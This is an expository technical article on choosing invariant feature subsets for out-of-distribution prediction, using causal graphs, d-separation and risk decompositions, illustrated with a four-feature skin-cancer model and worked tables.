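# Invariant feature subsets for out-of-distribution prediction: stability, accuracy and what finite data can identify

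## The prediction problem and a four-feature example

Out-of-distribution prediction means predicting an outcome in a setting where the data follow a different probability distribution from the data used to build the predictor. It arises when a hospital adopts a risk score developed at another hospital, or when a bank applies an old credit model to new applicants. One approach, from statistics and causal inference, is to find an *invariant subset*, a set of features whose relationship to the outcome stays the same across settings, and predict from those features alone. The predictor then stays valid when other relationships in the data change, but it may be less accurate because the discarded features often carry information about the outcome. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the settings differ and how much of that difference the analyst can detect with finite data.

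### A predictor that fails in a second population

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) motivate *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* with the task of predicting skin cancer from two of its causes and two of its symptoms. Suppose the patients in the training data differ in skin tone from the patients the predictor will be used on, and one of the symptoms looks different on darker skin. The weight the predictor learned for that symptom will then be wrong for the new patients, even if the disease arises in exactly the same way in both groups.

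The premise is realistic. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of the field, notes that malignant lesions look different on different skin tones and that many public image collections show mostly lighter skin. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on medical image classifiers, describes a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna and applied without retraining to images from Barcelona. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas that the model detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. These figures don't show what caused the drop, since cameras, patient mix and labelling practice can all differ between two clinics.

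Intensive care shows more clearly why some features predict poorly in new settings. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and that effect should be much the same in every hospital. But clinicians give them to severely ill patients, so their use is also associated with higher mortality, and the strength of that association depends on each hospital's treatment policy. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish relationships one would expect to be stable from those that can shift. A model that relies on vasopressor use to predict death has partly learned the prescribing practices of the hospitals in its training data.

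### Environments, risk and what the analyst knows of the target

An *environment* is a setting, such as a hospital, a region or an experimental condition, with its own joint distribution of the features X and the outcome Y. For instance, Londschien and colleagues use nine intensive-care databases from three continents, covering 400,000 patients. The predictor is trained on data from the *source* environments and used in the *target* environment.

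The *risk* of a predictor h in an environment D is its expected loss there. With squared loss, the usual choice for numerical outcomes,

R_D(h) = E_D[(Y − h(X))²].

A predictor's *excess risk* in D is its risk in D minus the lowest risk that any predictor of the same class (all linear functions, say) achieves there. Some environments are noisier than others, so a high risk does not necessarily mean that the predictor is bad.

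The natural baseline is the *full-feature predictor*, which uses every feature and minimises the average loss over the pooled source data. Machine-learning papers call this approach empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given enough data, it gives the best predictor in its class for the pooled sources, but the predictor is fitted without any information about the target.

The analyst's other options depend on what target data are available. With none, the problem is *domain generalisation*, where the analyst must choose a predictor in advance and only an assumption about how the target may differ can justify the choice. Often the analyst has the features of target cases but not their outcomes, as with new patients who have not yet been diagnosed, and the problem is *unsupervised domain adaptation*. If the outcomes of a few target cases are also known, it becomes *supervised domain adaptation*.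 Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) point out in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that with unlimited labelled target data, nothing can beat training on the target alone.

Using unlabelled target data can make predictions worse. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, worked out exact risks for a method called domain invariant projection. In its simplest form, the method chooses the linear predictor with the lowest source risk among those whose average prediction is the same in the source and the target. In their first example, where the features are causes of Y, plain regression on the source has a target risk of 0.200, while the constrained method has a target risk of 16.333. The shift in the causes moves the average outcome by 4, but the constraint keeps the average prediction the same, and the resulting squared error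 of 16 makes up nearly all of the risk.

Their second example reverses the causal arrows, so that the features are effects of Y, and the shift affects only the features. The average outcome is then the same in both environments, and the constraint cuts the target risk from 2.600 to 0.086. If the outcome shifts too, the constraint again hurts, raising the risk from 0.200 to 4.066. Whether the same unlabelled data help or hurt therefore depends on the direction of causation and on what has shifted.

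### From covariate shift to invariant subsets

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls the problem unsolvable without assumptions, because an arbitrary target may be unrelated to the sources. The older assumption, *covariate shift*, is that the distribution of Y given all the features is the same everywhere and only the distribution of the features changes. The symptom that looks different on darker skin violates this assumption. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, in a paper first posted in 2015, assumed only that the distribution of Y is stable given some subset of the features. That same year Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (published in a journal in 2016), searched for stable subsets in order to find causes, because the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes does not change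 when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system. This principle goes back at least to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who discussed it as "autonomy" in 1944. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, applied causal inference to adaptation without requiring prior knowledge of the causal graph or of which variables had changed. According to Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, some later methods for finding causes estimate a single invariant model by optimisation, while others test for invariance and control the rate of false discoveries. Kostin and colleagues address the newer question of how many labelled target cases it takes before any of this knowledge improves a prediction.

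### Causal models and shift sets

*Structural causal models* give the reason to expect a stable subset. Such a model has one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The direct causes are the variable's *parents*, and the variable is their *child*. Its *descendants* are its children, their children, and so on. Drawing an arrow from each parent to each of its children gives the causal graph, which in this literature usually has no cycles.

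These equations are stronger claims than a regression. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat each one as a mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. Leaving a variable out of an equation is also a claim that changing that variable, with the listed causes and the noise held fixed, would not affect the variable the equation determines.

An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. It may set a variable to a constant, as when a trial gives every patient the same dose, or make a milder change, such as adding a fixed amount or changing the noise. Either kind can alter the variable and its descendants, but not its parents.

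The same scheme covers differences between environments. The *shift set* contains the variables whose equation or noise distribution differs between environments. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines a diagram with an extra arrow into each of these variables. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) use a single environment node E, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may change. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in all the environments.

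Kühne and colleagues study shifts that people cause on purpose. Their example is a car insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Customers who learn the formula can lower their predicted chance of a claim by fitting more safety features or choosing another colour, but only the safety features lower the actual chance.

### The four-feature example

Kostin and colleagues model the skin-cancer case with four features and five equations. X1 and X2 are the causes, and X3 and X4 are the symptoms, of which only X3 shifts. The noise terms U are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, X1, X2 and X3 each receive an extra amount t.

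| Variable | Equation in the source | Equation in the target | Mean in the source | Mean in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | U1 | U1 + t | 0 | t |
| X2 | U2 | U2 + t | 0 | t |
| Y | X1 + X2 + U_Y | X1 + X2 + U_Y | 0 | 2t |
| X3 | Y + U3 | Y + U3 + t | 0 | 3t |
| X4 | Y + U4 | Y + U4 | 0 | 2t |

The shift set is {X1, X2, X3}. The averages of Y and X4 move by 2t because of changes passed on through X1 and X2, but their own equations do not change, so they are not in the set. Comparing each feature's distribution across the two environments would therefore flag all four features and would not single out X3 as the problematic one.

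Kostin and colleagues draw the noise from a uniform distribution. We use Gaussian noise with the same variance instead, which makes the best predictor from any set of these features linear. Under uniform noise, the same formulas give only the best *linear* predictor.

In the source, Y equals X1 + X2 plus noise of variance 1, and X3 and X4 each equal Y plus noise of variance 1. X1 + X2, X3 and X4 are therefore three equally noisy readings of Y, and the best full-feature predictor is their average, (X1 + X2 + X3 + X4)/3. In the target, the reading from X3 is too high by t, so the prediction is too high by t/3 on average. At t = 3 the average error equals the standard deviation of the noise in Y, and it keeps growing with t. More source data would not help, because this predictor is already optimal for the source.

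The graph, with E for the environment:

```
      E ------------+
     / \            |
    v   v           |
   X1   X2          |
     \ /            |
      v             v
      Y ----------> X3
      |
      v
      X4
```

### Reading stability off the graph

A feature set S is safe to carry from source to target if Y is independent of E once the features in S are known. A rule called *d-separation* finds such sets from the graph alone. It considers every path between E and Y, where a path may run along the arrows or against them. In the form that Pearl and Bareinboim give, S *blocks* a path in either of two situations:

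- some variable on the path belongs to S and has an arrow leading out of it along the path;
- two arrows of the path collide at some variable, and neither that variable nor any of its descendants belongs to S.

If S blocks every path between E and Y, then Y is independent of E given S, whatever the equations are. The converse also requires faithfulness, an assumption that rules out effects that cancel exactly.

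Three paths connect E and Y. Two run through the causes, E → X1 → Y and E → X2 → Y, and knowing X1 and X2 blocks both. The third is E → X3 ← Y, where two arrows collide at X3, so it stays blocked as long as X3 is left out. The set {X1, X2} therefore passes. Adding X4 opens nothing, because X4 is an effect of Y and lies on no path between E and Y. Adding X3 opens the third path. Suppose that t = 3 and a patient has X3 = 6. In the source, this reading suggests a Y of about 6, but in the target the shift contributes 3 of the 6, so the same reading suggests a Y of about 3. What X3 implies about Y therefore depends on the environment, even when X1 and X2 are known. Dropping X2 from the set also fails, because the shift in X2 then affects Y and nothing in the set accounts for it.

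This argument assumes that there is no arrow from E to Y. If the mechanism of the outcome differed between the environments, the direct path E → Y would have no intermediate variable to condition on, so no set of features could block it. Skin cancer shows that the assumption can fail. According to *Malignant Melanoma*, a review of the disease, the lifetime risk in the United States is about 2.6% for White people and 0.1% for Black people. A single mechanism acting on different values of the causes could produce that gap, just as the mean of Y moves by 2t in the example. But the review also notes that melanomas of acral skin (the palms, the soles and under the nails) predominantly affect dark-skinned populations and do not depend on ultraviolet radiation. If the outcome includes both these and sun-related melanomas, the correct weight for sun exposure may differ between the populations, and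 even a predictor built only on causes would then use the wrong weight in the new population.

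## Listing the invariant subsets

In the skin-cancer example, both {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4} pass the graph test, so either is safe to predict from. There is usually more than one safe set, and the number depends on how strictly one defines a stable relationship, which environments one compares, and whether something unmeasured affects the outcome.

### Full invariance and weaker versions

A set S of features is invariant across a collection of environments if Y is independent of the environment E given X_S, written Y ⊥ E | X_S. This means the whole distribution of Y given X_S = x is the same in every environment, for almost every value x. The *invariant family* is the collection of all invariant sets. A set is *source-invariant* if the property holds across the source environments, and *target-invariant* if it also holds between the sources and the target.

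Patel (2026) points out in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that the comparison makes sense only at feature values that occur in all the environments. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, nobody can tell from their records whether mortality depends on age in the same way in both.

Because whole distributions are hard to compare, methods often require only that the conditional mean of Y given X_S be the same in every environment. Under squared loss, this keeps the best predictor from S the same, but the spread of its errors can still change. For instance, the environments in the four-feature example might differ only in the variance of X1, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The mean of Y given X2 alone is X2 in both, so {X2} meets the requirement. But the variance of Y around that mean is 2 in the first environment and 5 in the second, so prediction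 intervals computed in the first would be too narrow in the second.

Zhang and colleagues require equal least-squares coefficients and equal mean squared error across environments. This criterion detects the change from 2 to 5 and rejects {X2}. When Y given X_S is normal with a linear mean and a constant variance, the criterion is equivalent to full invariance, because the coefficients and the error variance then determine the whole conditional distribution. Otherwise it can miss a change in the distribution's shape. If X1 were normal in one environment and uniform in the other, with the same mean and variance, {X2} would pass even though very large errors would occur more often in the normal environment.

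The least-squares criterion can also reject a set that is fully invariant. If the true relationship is curved, the best-fitting straight line depends on where the feature values lie, so a shift in the features alone changes the coefficients. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem for the parents of Y by assuming that Y is a linear function of them plus independent noise.

Dropping the requirement of equal errors allows more sets. Zhang and colleagues note that invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for finding a representation of the features on which one prediction rule is best in every environment, reduces to requiring equal coefficients when the representation is a subset and the loss is squared error. The condition is even weaker with a loss that only counts mistakes. Kühne and colleagues construct a case with a yes-or-no outcome, Y, and two features. One feature is a cause of Y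 and predicts it correctly 75% of the time in every environment. The other is a copy of Y that is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three training environments. In all three, the best rule based on the copy is to predict that Y equals it, so IRM's condition accepts the copy. In a fourth environment, the copy is wrong 80% of the time, so the same rule is right only 20% of the time. Full invariance would have ruled out the copy, since the probability of Y given the copy differs among the training environments.

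*Invariant* without a qualifier means fully invariant below.

### Why the parents qualify, and what one can add to them

Suppose that the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise U_Y are the same in every environment, and that the noise terms of different variables are independent. Write Y = f(X_PA, U_Y), where PA stands for the parents of Y. Since U_Y is independent of the parents, in every environment e

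P_e(Y ≤ y | X_PA = x) = P(f(x, U_Y) ≤ y).

The right-hand side does not depend on e, so the set of parents is invariant.

We can also condition on features R that are not descendants of Y. The model computes R without using Y, and therefore without using U_Y, so U_Y is jointly independent of the parents and R. The same formula then holds given the parents and R, and it does not depend on the value of R. Every set that contains all the parents of Y and none of its descendants is therefore invariant.

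The argument works only if the set contains all of Y's parents. Suppose Y has a single parent P, whose distribution does not shift, and another feature Z depends on both P and the environment E: E → Z ← P → Y. The empty set is invariant because nothing that affects Y has changed. But {Z} is not invariant, even though Z isn't a descendant of Y, because the same value of Z is evidence for different values of P in different environments.

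For the same reason, one cannot build an invariant set by checking features one at a time. Patel stresses that invariance is a property of the set, not of its individual features. In the four-feature example, neither X1 nor X2 alone is invariant between source and target, but the pair is.

### An exact description of the family

The sets just described are always in the family. Patel proves that there are no others if the environments satisfy two conditions:

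- *descendant activation*: for every set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments;
- *parent activation*: the same is true of every set that lacks a parent of Y.

Writing DE(Y) for the descendants, the invariant family is then

{S : PA(Y) ⊆ S and S ∩ DE(Y) = ∅}.

The proof is short because the conditions come close to assuming the result: each one excludes one kind of unwanted set. Patel acknowledges this and does not derive the conditions from weaker assumptions about the graph. Separating the conditions is useful because researchers often ask for "sufficiently diverse" environments, which combines two requirements that can fail independently and with different consequences.

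When descendant activation fails, the family includes sets that contain stable effects of Y. In the four-feature example, the symptom X4 never shifts, so {X1, X2, X4} is invariant. This makes it harder to identify the causes of Y, since X4 is not one of them, but it helps prediction because X4 carries information about Y that the causes do not.

When parent activation fails, the list of invariant subsets also includes sets that omit a parent. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Y has parents X1 and X3, X2 is a cause of X3, and X4 is an effect of Y. (These are not the features of the skin-cancer example.) One environment is undisturbed, and the other two involve interventions on X1 and X2. The equation for X3 never changes, so X2 can stand in for X3. In a regression of Y on X1 and X2, the coefficient of X2 is the effect of X2 on X3 times the effect of X3 on Y, which is the same in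 all three environments. The error variance is also the same in all three, although it is larger than in a regression on X1 and X3 because the error now includes the noise in X3. If there were also an environment with an intervention on X3, the regression on X1 and X2 would no longer be invariant.

Intervening on every parent is still not quite enough, because the effects must not cancel or disappear. Patel gives the example of an outcome whose response to its causes levels off. A large shift in one cause can push the outcome onto the flat part of the curve, where shifts in the other causes make no difference. Sets that omit those other causes then look invariant, and an analyst cannot check for this from the data.

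Patel also tested the description on simulated models with eight features, three of them parents. The invariance test accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets made of the parents and one extra non-descendant, at sample sizes from 500 to 2,000. There were only eight models, and the simulation satisfied the assumptions by design, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show that real environments meet the two conditions.

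### The smallest set and the intersection

Under both conditions the parents are the smallest invariant set, in the sense that every other invariant set contains them. Without parent activation there may be no smallest set. Writing {1,2} for {X1, X2} and so on, the family in Zhang and colleagues' example is

{1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {1,2,3,4}.

Both {1,2} and {1,3} are minimal, meaning that removing any feature from either set breaks its invariance. The set of parents is {1,3}.

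*Invariant causal prediction* (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, deals with this ambiguity by returning the intersection of all the invariant sets. The set of parents of Y is one of these sets, so the intersection contains only parents. This holds for any environments that share the same mechanism for Y. If both activation conditions hold, the intersection is exactly the set of parents. In the example above, the intersection is {1}. With a single environment, every subset is invariant, including the empty one, so the intersection is empty.

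The rule therefore errs by leaving out true causes, not by including false ones. It did so in Patel's simulations, where the intersection scored 0.41 when parent activation held, 0.15 when it held weakly and 0.03 when it failed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true parents. At 0.03, the method returned almost nothing. With finite data, the guarantee against false causes also requires the invariance test to accept the true parents.

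This caution suits the search for causes, but it can hurt prediction, because an intersection of invariant sets need not be invariant. The intersection here, {1}, is not in the list above, so a predictor built on it can be less stable than one built on any of the six intersected sets.

### The stable blanket and the largest invariant set

For prediction, the larger invariant sets are more interesting. Assume for now that the graph is known and that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. Including a shifted child of Y in S, such as X3 in the example, opens a path between E and Y, and so does including any descendant of that child. Under faithfulness, no invariant set can therefore contain any of these features, as Kühne and colleagues note. The remaining features form the *largest invariant set*, which contains every other invariant set.

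An invariant set is *maximal* if no larger invariant set contains it. If there are no hidden common causes, there is only one maximal set.

The *stable blanket* is a trimmed version of the largest set. It consists of

- the parents of Y;
- the children of Y that are neither shifted nor downstream of a shifted child;
- the other parents of those children.

The other parents belong in the set because they make the children more informative about Y. For example, if a symptom depends on both the disease and medication, knowing the medication makes the symptom a better predictor of the disease. These other parents are never downstream of a shifted child of Y, since the child they affect would then be downstream of it too.

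Authors use the name "stable blanket" for different sets. Kostin and colleagues apply it to the largest set, while Kühne and colleagues apply it to the trimmed one. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, also defines it as the smallest set that retains all the information about Y contained in the features unaffected by the shifted children.

The two sets can differ without any difference in the predictor. Suppose that one of the causes in the skin-cancer example is sun exposure, and that the analyst also records latitude, which affects the disease only through sun exposure. The largest invariant set then includes latitude and the stable blanket does not. But once sun exposure is known, latitude says nothing more about Y, and the best predictor from the larger set gives it no weight. In general, the features that the trimming removes are independent of Y given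 those that stay, so

E[Y | largest invariant set] = E[Y | stable blanket].

With limited data, the fitted predictors will still differ somewhat because the larger set has more coefficients to estimate. In the original four-feature example, both sets are {1,2,4}.

### All sixteen subsets of the example

The four-feature example is small enough to check every subset. Its environments differ only in amounts added to some of the variables. This leaves the slopes and the error variance of the best predictor from any subset unchanged, and only the intercept can move. A subset is therefore invariant exactly when its intercept stays the same, and the change is

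(change in the mean of Y) − Σ_j b_j × (change in the mean of X_j),

where b_j is the coefficient of X_j in the source regression on that subset. Take {3} as an example. The regression coefficient of Y on X3 is 3/4. Between source and target the mean of Y rises by 2t and that of X3 by 3t, so the intercept changes by 2t − (3/4)(3t) = −t/4.

The table gives this change for two comparisons. The first is between two sources, where the second source adds an amount a to X1 and changes nothing else. The other is the original comparison between source and target, where X1, X2 and X3 each increase by t.

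| Features in the set | Change between the two sources | Change between source and target |
|---|---|---|
| none | a | 2t |
| 1 | 0 | t |
| 2 | a | t |
| 3 | a/4 | −t/4 |
| 4 | a/4 | t/2 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | −t/3 |
| 1, 4 | 0 | t/3 |
| 2, 3 | a/3 | −t/3 |
| 2, 4 | a/3 | t/3 |
| 3, 4 | a/7 | −t/7 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | −t/2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0 | −t/5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | a/5 | −t/5 |
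| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | −t/3 |

Only {1,2} and {1,2,4} are invariant between source and target. All eight sets that contain X1 are invariant between the two sources. Kostin and colleagues list the same families. ICP would return the intersection of the eight sets, {1}. X1 is a cause of Y, but {1} is not target-invariant. A predictor that uses X1 alone does not account for the shift in X2, so its predictions in the target are too low by t on average.

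The full set {1,2,3,4} is also among the eight. An analyst who checked the full-feature predictor in both sources would find it perfectly stable but learn nothing about its failure in the target. Kostin and colleagues point out that IRM returns the full-feature predictor here. The related methods V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between sources, and group DRO, which minimises the largest source risk, also return it. More data from the same two sources would not help, because X3 behaves identically in both. Only knowledge of the graph and the shifts, or data from the target, can separate the two target-invariant sets from the other six.

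Data from further environments can help, though, since adding an environment can only shrink the family. A set must give the same distribution of Y in every pair of environments, and a new environment adds pairs without removing any. In the example the family could shrink as follows:

| Source added | Invariant family | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| First source | all 16 subsets | empty |
| X1 shifted | the 8 sets containing 1 | {1} |
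| X2 shifted | the 4 sets containing 1 and 2 | {1,2} |
| X3 shifted | {1,2} and {1,2,4} | {1,2} |
| X4 shifted | {1,2} | {1,2} |

Parent activation holds once the third source is included, but descendant activation holds only once the fifth is. The fifth source is therefore needed to finish identifying the causes, but including it may make prediction worse. If X4 behaves in the target as it did in the first four sources, {1,2,4} would still be a good choice there, but adding the one unusual source has removed it from the list. This is one reason to take seriously Kostin and colleagues' warning that the source-invariant family need not contain the best set for the target.

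### Hidden common causes

The proof that the parents are invariant relied on U_Y being independent of them. An unmeasured variable that affects both Y and one of its parents breaks that independence. Consider again the blood-pressure drugs in intensive care, and suppose that the hospitals' records omit the severity of the illness, which affects both treatment and death. If treatment is the only feature, there are two sets to try, and neither is invariant:

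- With the empty set, a hospital's policy affects mortality through the drug.
- With treatment in the set, the hospital becomes informative about severity, because a treated patient is probably sicker in a hospital that seldom gives the drug.

Kühne and colleagues use a graph of this form to show that the invariant family can be empty even when the mechanism of Y does not change.

In milder cases invariant sets exist, but no single one contains all the others. Another of their examples has three features, here called A, B and C. A is an effect of Y and equals wY plus noise. The environment shifts B, and C equals B plus noise. All the noise terms have variance 1. One hidden cause correlates the noise in A with the noise in B, and another correlates Y with the noise in C. Both correlations are 1/2.

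The invariant sets are the empty set, {A}, {B} and {B,C}. Feature C alone is not invariant, because it moves with B. But once B is known, the difference C − B recovers the noise in C, which is related to Y in the same way everywhere. The maximal sets are therefore {A} and {B,C}. Their union is not invariant, because the information A and B together provide about Y depends on the size of the shift.

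The graph does not determine which maximal set is better. The risk is 1/(1 + w²) with {A} and 3/4 with {B,C}, so {A} is much better at w = 2, where its risk is 0.20, but slightly worse at w = 1/2, where its risk is 0.80. Kühne and colleagues note that a predictor based on A and the difference C − B is also invariant. Its risk is 3/(3w² + 4), or about 0.19 at w = 2 and 0.63 at w = 1/2, which is lower than with either maximal set. A list of invariant subsets would not include this predictor, because it uses all three features and {A,B,C} is not invariant.

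Xiang gives a general construction. Hidden common causes can link a shifted feature to a child of Y through a chain of other features. To keep the chain blocked, the analyst drops a suitable feature on it, along with that feature's descendants. The smallest set that holds all the remaining information about Y is a *stable frontier*. Different choices of the feature to drop can lead to different frontiers. In Xiang's eight-feature example, one choice gives {1,3,4,5,8} and another gives {1,5,6,7}.

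According to Kostin and colleagues, d features can have 2^(d/4) maximal sets, or 1,024 for 40 features, even when the analyst knows the graph and the shift set completely. The number can grow this quickly because independent choices multiply. If one attaches k separate copies of the features A, B and C to the same outcome, each copy can contribute either A or the pair B and C. This gives 2^k maximal sets from d = 3k features, which is 2^(d/3), so 2^(d/4) is not an upper limit.

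Hidden causes can also make features useful that would otherwise be redundant. Kühne and colleagues used a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose sensors measure light from a source with adjustable colours. They computed a yes-or-no outcome from one of the sensors, and the shifts affected two readings at another position. A graph without hidden causes gave a stable blanket containing only the colour settings. But that graph implied that certain sensors were independent given the colours, and tests on the training data rejected this. The researchers suspected a hidden influence such as background light. Adding it to the graph brought two more sensor readings into the blanket, because in the new graph they carried information about the background light, which also affected the outcome.

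### Partial knowledge of the graph and the shifts

An analyst seldom knows the whole graph and shift set, so Kostin and colleagues propose listing every feature set that could be the right one. For a given graph and shift set, they take the maximal sets that d-separate Y from the environment. If several graphs or shift sets are possible, they do this for each combination and pool the results. They call the resulting list a *sufficient invariance collection*.

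In the four-feature example, assume that the mechanism of Y does not shift. The collection then depends as follows on what else the analyst knows:

| Knowledge | Sets in the collection |
|---|---|
| Graph known, shift set known to be {X1, X2, X3} | {1,2,4} |
| Graph known, X3 known to shift, X4 uncertain | {1,2} and {1,2,4} |
| Graph known, shifts unknown | {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,2,3,4} |
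| Graph and shifts unknown | all 16 subsets |

When the graph is known, uncertainty about whether the causes X1 and X2 shift adds no sets to the list, because every maximal set contains both. The list depends only on whether each of the two symptoms shifts.

The collection always contains a set that predicts at least as well in the target as the best target-invariant set. This is because the true graph and shift set are among the possibilities, and any set that passes the graph test for them is contained in a maximal set that also passes. The best predictor on the larger set has no higher risk, since the extra features can be given no weight. The source-invariant family has no such guarantee, but an analyst can estimate it without knowing the graph. If the mechanism of Y is stable and there are no hidden common causes, the family contains at least the set of Y's parents, which is also target-invariant.

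The two approaches can be combined. With the two sources that differ only in X1, the intersection {1} is a poor basis for prediction, but it shows that X1 is a parent of Y, so the analyst can discard every graph in which X1 is not a parent of Y. Kostin and colleagues show that, when the shifts are unknown, a feature that is a parent of Y in all the remaining graphs belongs to every set in the collection. In the example, this reduces the sixteen candidates to the eight that contain X1, which are the same eight found by comparing the two sources.

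## Calculating what a restriction to invariant features costs

The graph test shows that {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4} are safe to use in the skin-cancer example, but not that either set predicts better in the target than the full-feature predictor. Leaving out the shifted symptom X3 loses information, while keeping it means using a prediction rule that is wrong in the target. Squared loss measures the error from each choice in the same units, so we can compare them directly.

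### Omission and instability

Let P be the source distribution and Q the target distribution, and write m_P(X) = E_P[Y | X] and m_Q(X) = E_Q[Y | X] for the mean of Y given all the features. The error of any predictor h in the target has two parts:

Y − h(X) = [Y − m_Q(X)] + [m_Q(X) − h(X)].

The first part averages zero at every value of X, and the second depends only on X. The cross term therefore vanishes when we square and average:

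R_Q(h) = E_Q[(Y − m_Q(X))²] + E_Q[(m_Q(X) − h(X))²].

No predictor can avoid the first term, so the second is the excess risk of h.

Now let h be the best source predictor from a subset S, which is m_P,S(X_S) = E_P[Y | X_S]. Define m_Q,S in the same way for the target. Since m_Q,S is the average of m_Q over the omitted features, the excess risk splits again:

E_Q[(m_Q(X) − m_Q,S(X_S))²] + E_Q[(m_Q,S(X_S) − m_P,S(X_S))²].

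Call the first term the *omission cost* and the second the *instability cost*. If S is target-invariant, m_P,S and m_Q,S are the same function and only the omission cost remains. If S contains every feature, only the instability cost remains. The restriction to an invariant set therefore pays exactly when

E_Q[(m_Q(X) − m_S(X_S))²] < E_Q[(m_Q(X) − m_P(X))²],

where m_S is the common version of m_P,S and m_Q,S. Both sides involve m_Q, so source data alone cannot settle the comparison.

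*When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives an example where the left side is larger. The task is to name the animal in a photograph. If every photograph shows the animal in its natural habitat, the background always helps. A predictor that uses only the animal then loses accuracy by omitting the background and gains nothing in return.

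The right side can be large even if the source and target differ only in how often each feature is missing. In an example from *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022), two features are exact copies of a hidden variable Z, and Y is Z plus noise. Suppose that the first copy is missing from 90% of source records and 10% of target records, that these rates are reversed for the second copy, and that missing values appear as zero. The best linear source predictor gives the copies weights of 0.11 and 0.99, and the best target predictor swaps them. The source predictor's excess risk in the target is 0.63 times the variance of Z.

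A fall in accuracy between source and target differs from the instability cost. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a model that predicts employment status, whose accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. Part of such a fall can occur because the target population has more people who are hard to predict, and part because employment depends on the features differently. The paper's method separates the two parts by comparing the source and target losses over the same distribution of features.

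An invariant predictor can also become less accurate under the first kind of change. Kühne and colleagues note that its risk in an environment e is E_e[Var(Y | X_S)], which rises if e contains more cases where Y is hard to predict from X_S. In linear models with Gaussian noise, the conditional variance is constant, so the risk is the same in every environment.

### The four-feature example in numbers

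The four-feature example is a model of this kind. Only the intercept of each subset's best predictor changes between environments, so a subset's target risk is its source risk plus the square of the intercept change calculated earlier.

X1 + X2, X3 and X4 are three equally noisy readings of Y, so averaging k of them gives a source risk of 1/k, which is 1 for {1,2}, 1/2 for {1,2,4} and 1/3 for all four features. In the target, the full-feature predictor has an average error of t/3, which adds t²/9 to its risk. The table also includes three other sets.

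| Features | Risk in the target | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.25 | 11.00 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3, 4 | 3/7 + t²/49 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2/5 + t²/25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.33 |

The lowest achievable risk in the target is 1/3 for every t, because someone who knew t could subtract it from X3 before averaging. Omitting features therefore adds 1/6 to the risk for {1,2,4} and 2/3 for {1,2}, while the shift adds t²/9 to the risk of the full set. The full set has lower risk than {1,2,4} until t² = 3/2 (t ≈ 1.22), and lower risk than the parents, {1,2}, until t² = 6 (t ≈ 2.45). The shift must therefore be twice as large to justify using only the causes as to justify using the causes and the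 stable symptom.

The gap of 1/2 between the two invariant sets is a *risk margin*, Δ, which Kostin and colleagues define as the difference in target risk between a candidate predictor and the best candidate.

For t² between 15/16 and 7/2, neither the full set nor {1,2,4} has the lowest risk. Up to t² = 35/24, the best sets are {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}, which tie. Above that, the best set is {3,4}, which leaves out both causes and keeps the shifted symptom. It does well because two errors partly cancel. A predictor built on the two symptoms pulls its estimate towards the source average of Y, which is too low for the target, while the shift in X3 pushes the estimate up. If X3 had shifted down by t, the errors would have added up and the risk would have been 3/7 + 25t²/49. Nobody could rely on {3,4} without knowing the direction of the shift, but its success shows that a set doesn't have to be invariant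 to have a low risk in one particular target.

The omission cost also depends on the source of the instability. Suppose that X3 does not shift on average but becomes noisier in the target, with its error variance rising from 1 to 1 + v. The full-feature predictor still gives X3 a weight of 1/3, so its risk is 1/3 + v/9. This exceeds the risk of {1,2,4} once v exceeds 3/2, the same break-even point as before. But X3 now carries less information, so leaving it out increases the risk by less. At v = 3/2 the omission cost of {1,2,4} is 1/12, half its value under the mean shift.

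### Estimation error

These calculations assume unlimited source data. Fitting a predictor ĝ to finite data adds E_Q[(m_S(X_S) − ĝ(X_S))²] to the risk. The total risk then has the three parts that *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) derives for squared loss: noise that no predictor can remove, information lost by restricting the inputs, and error in fitting the restricted predictor.

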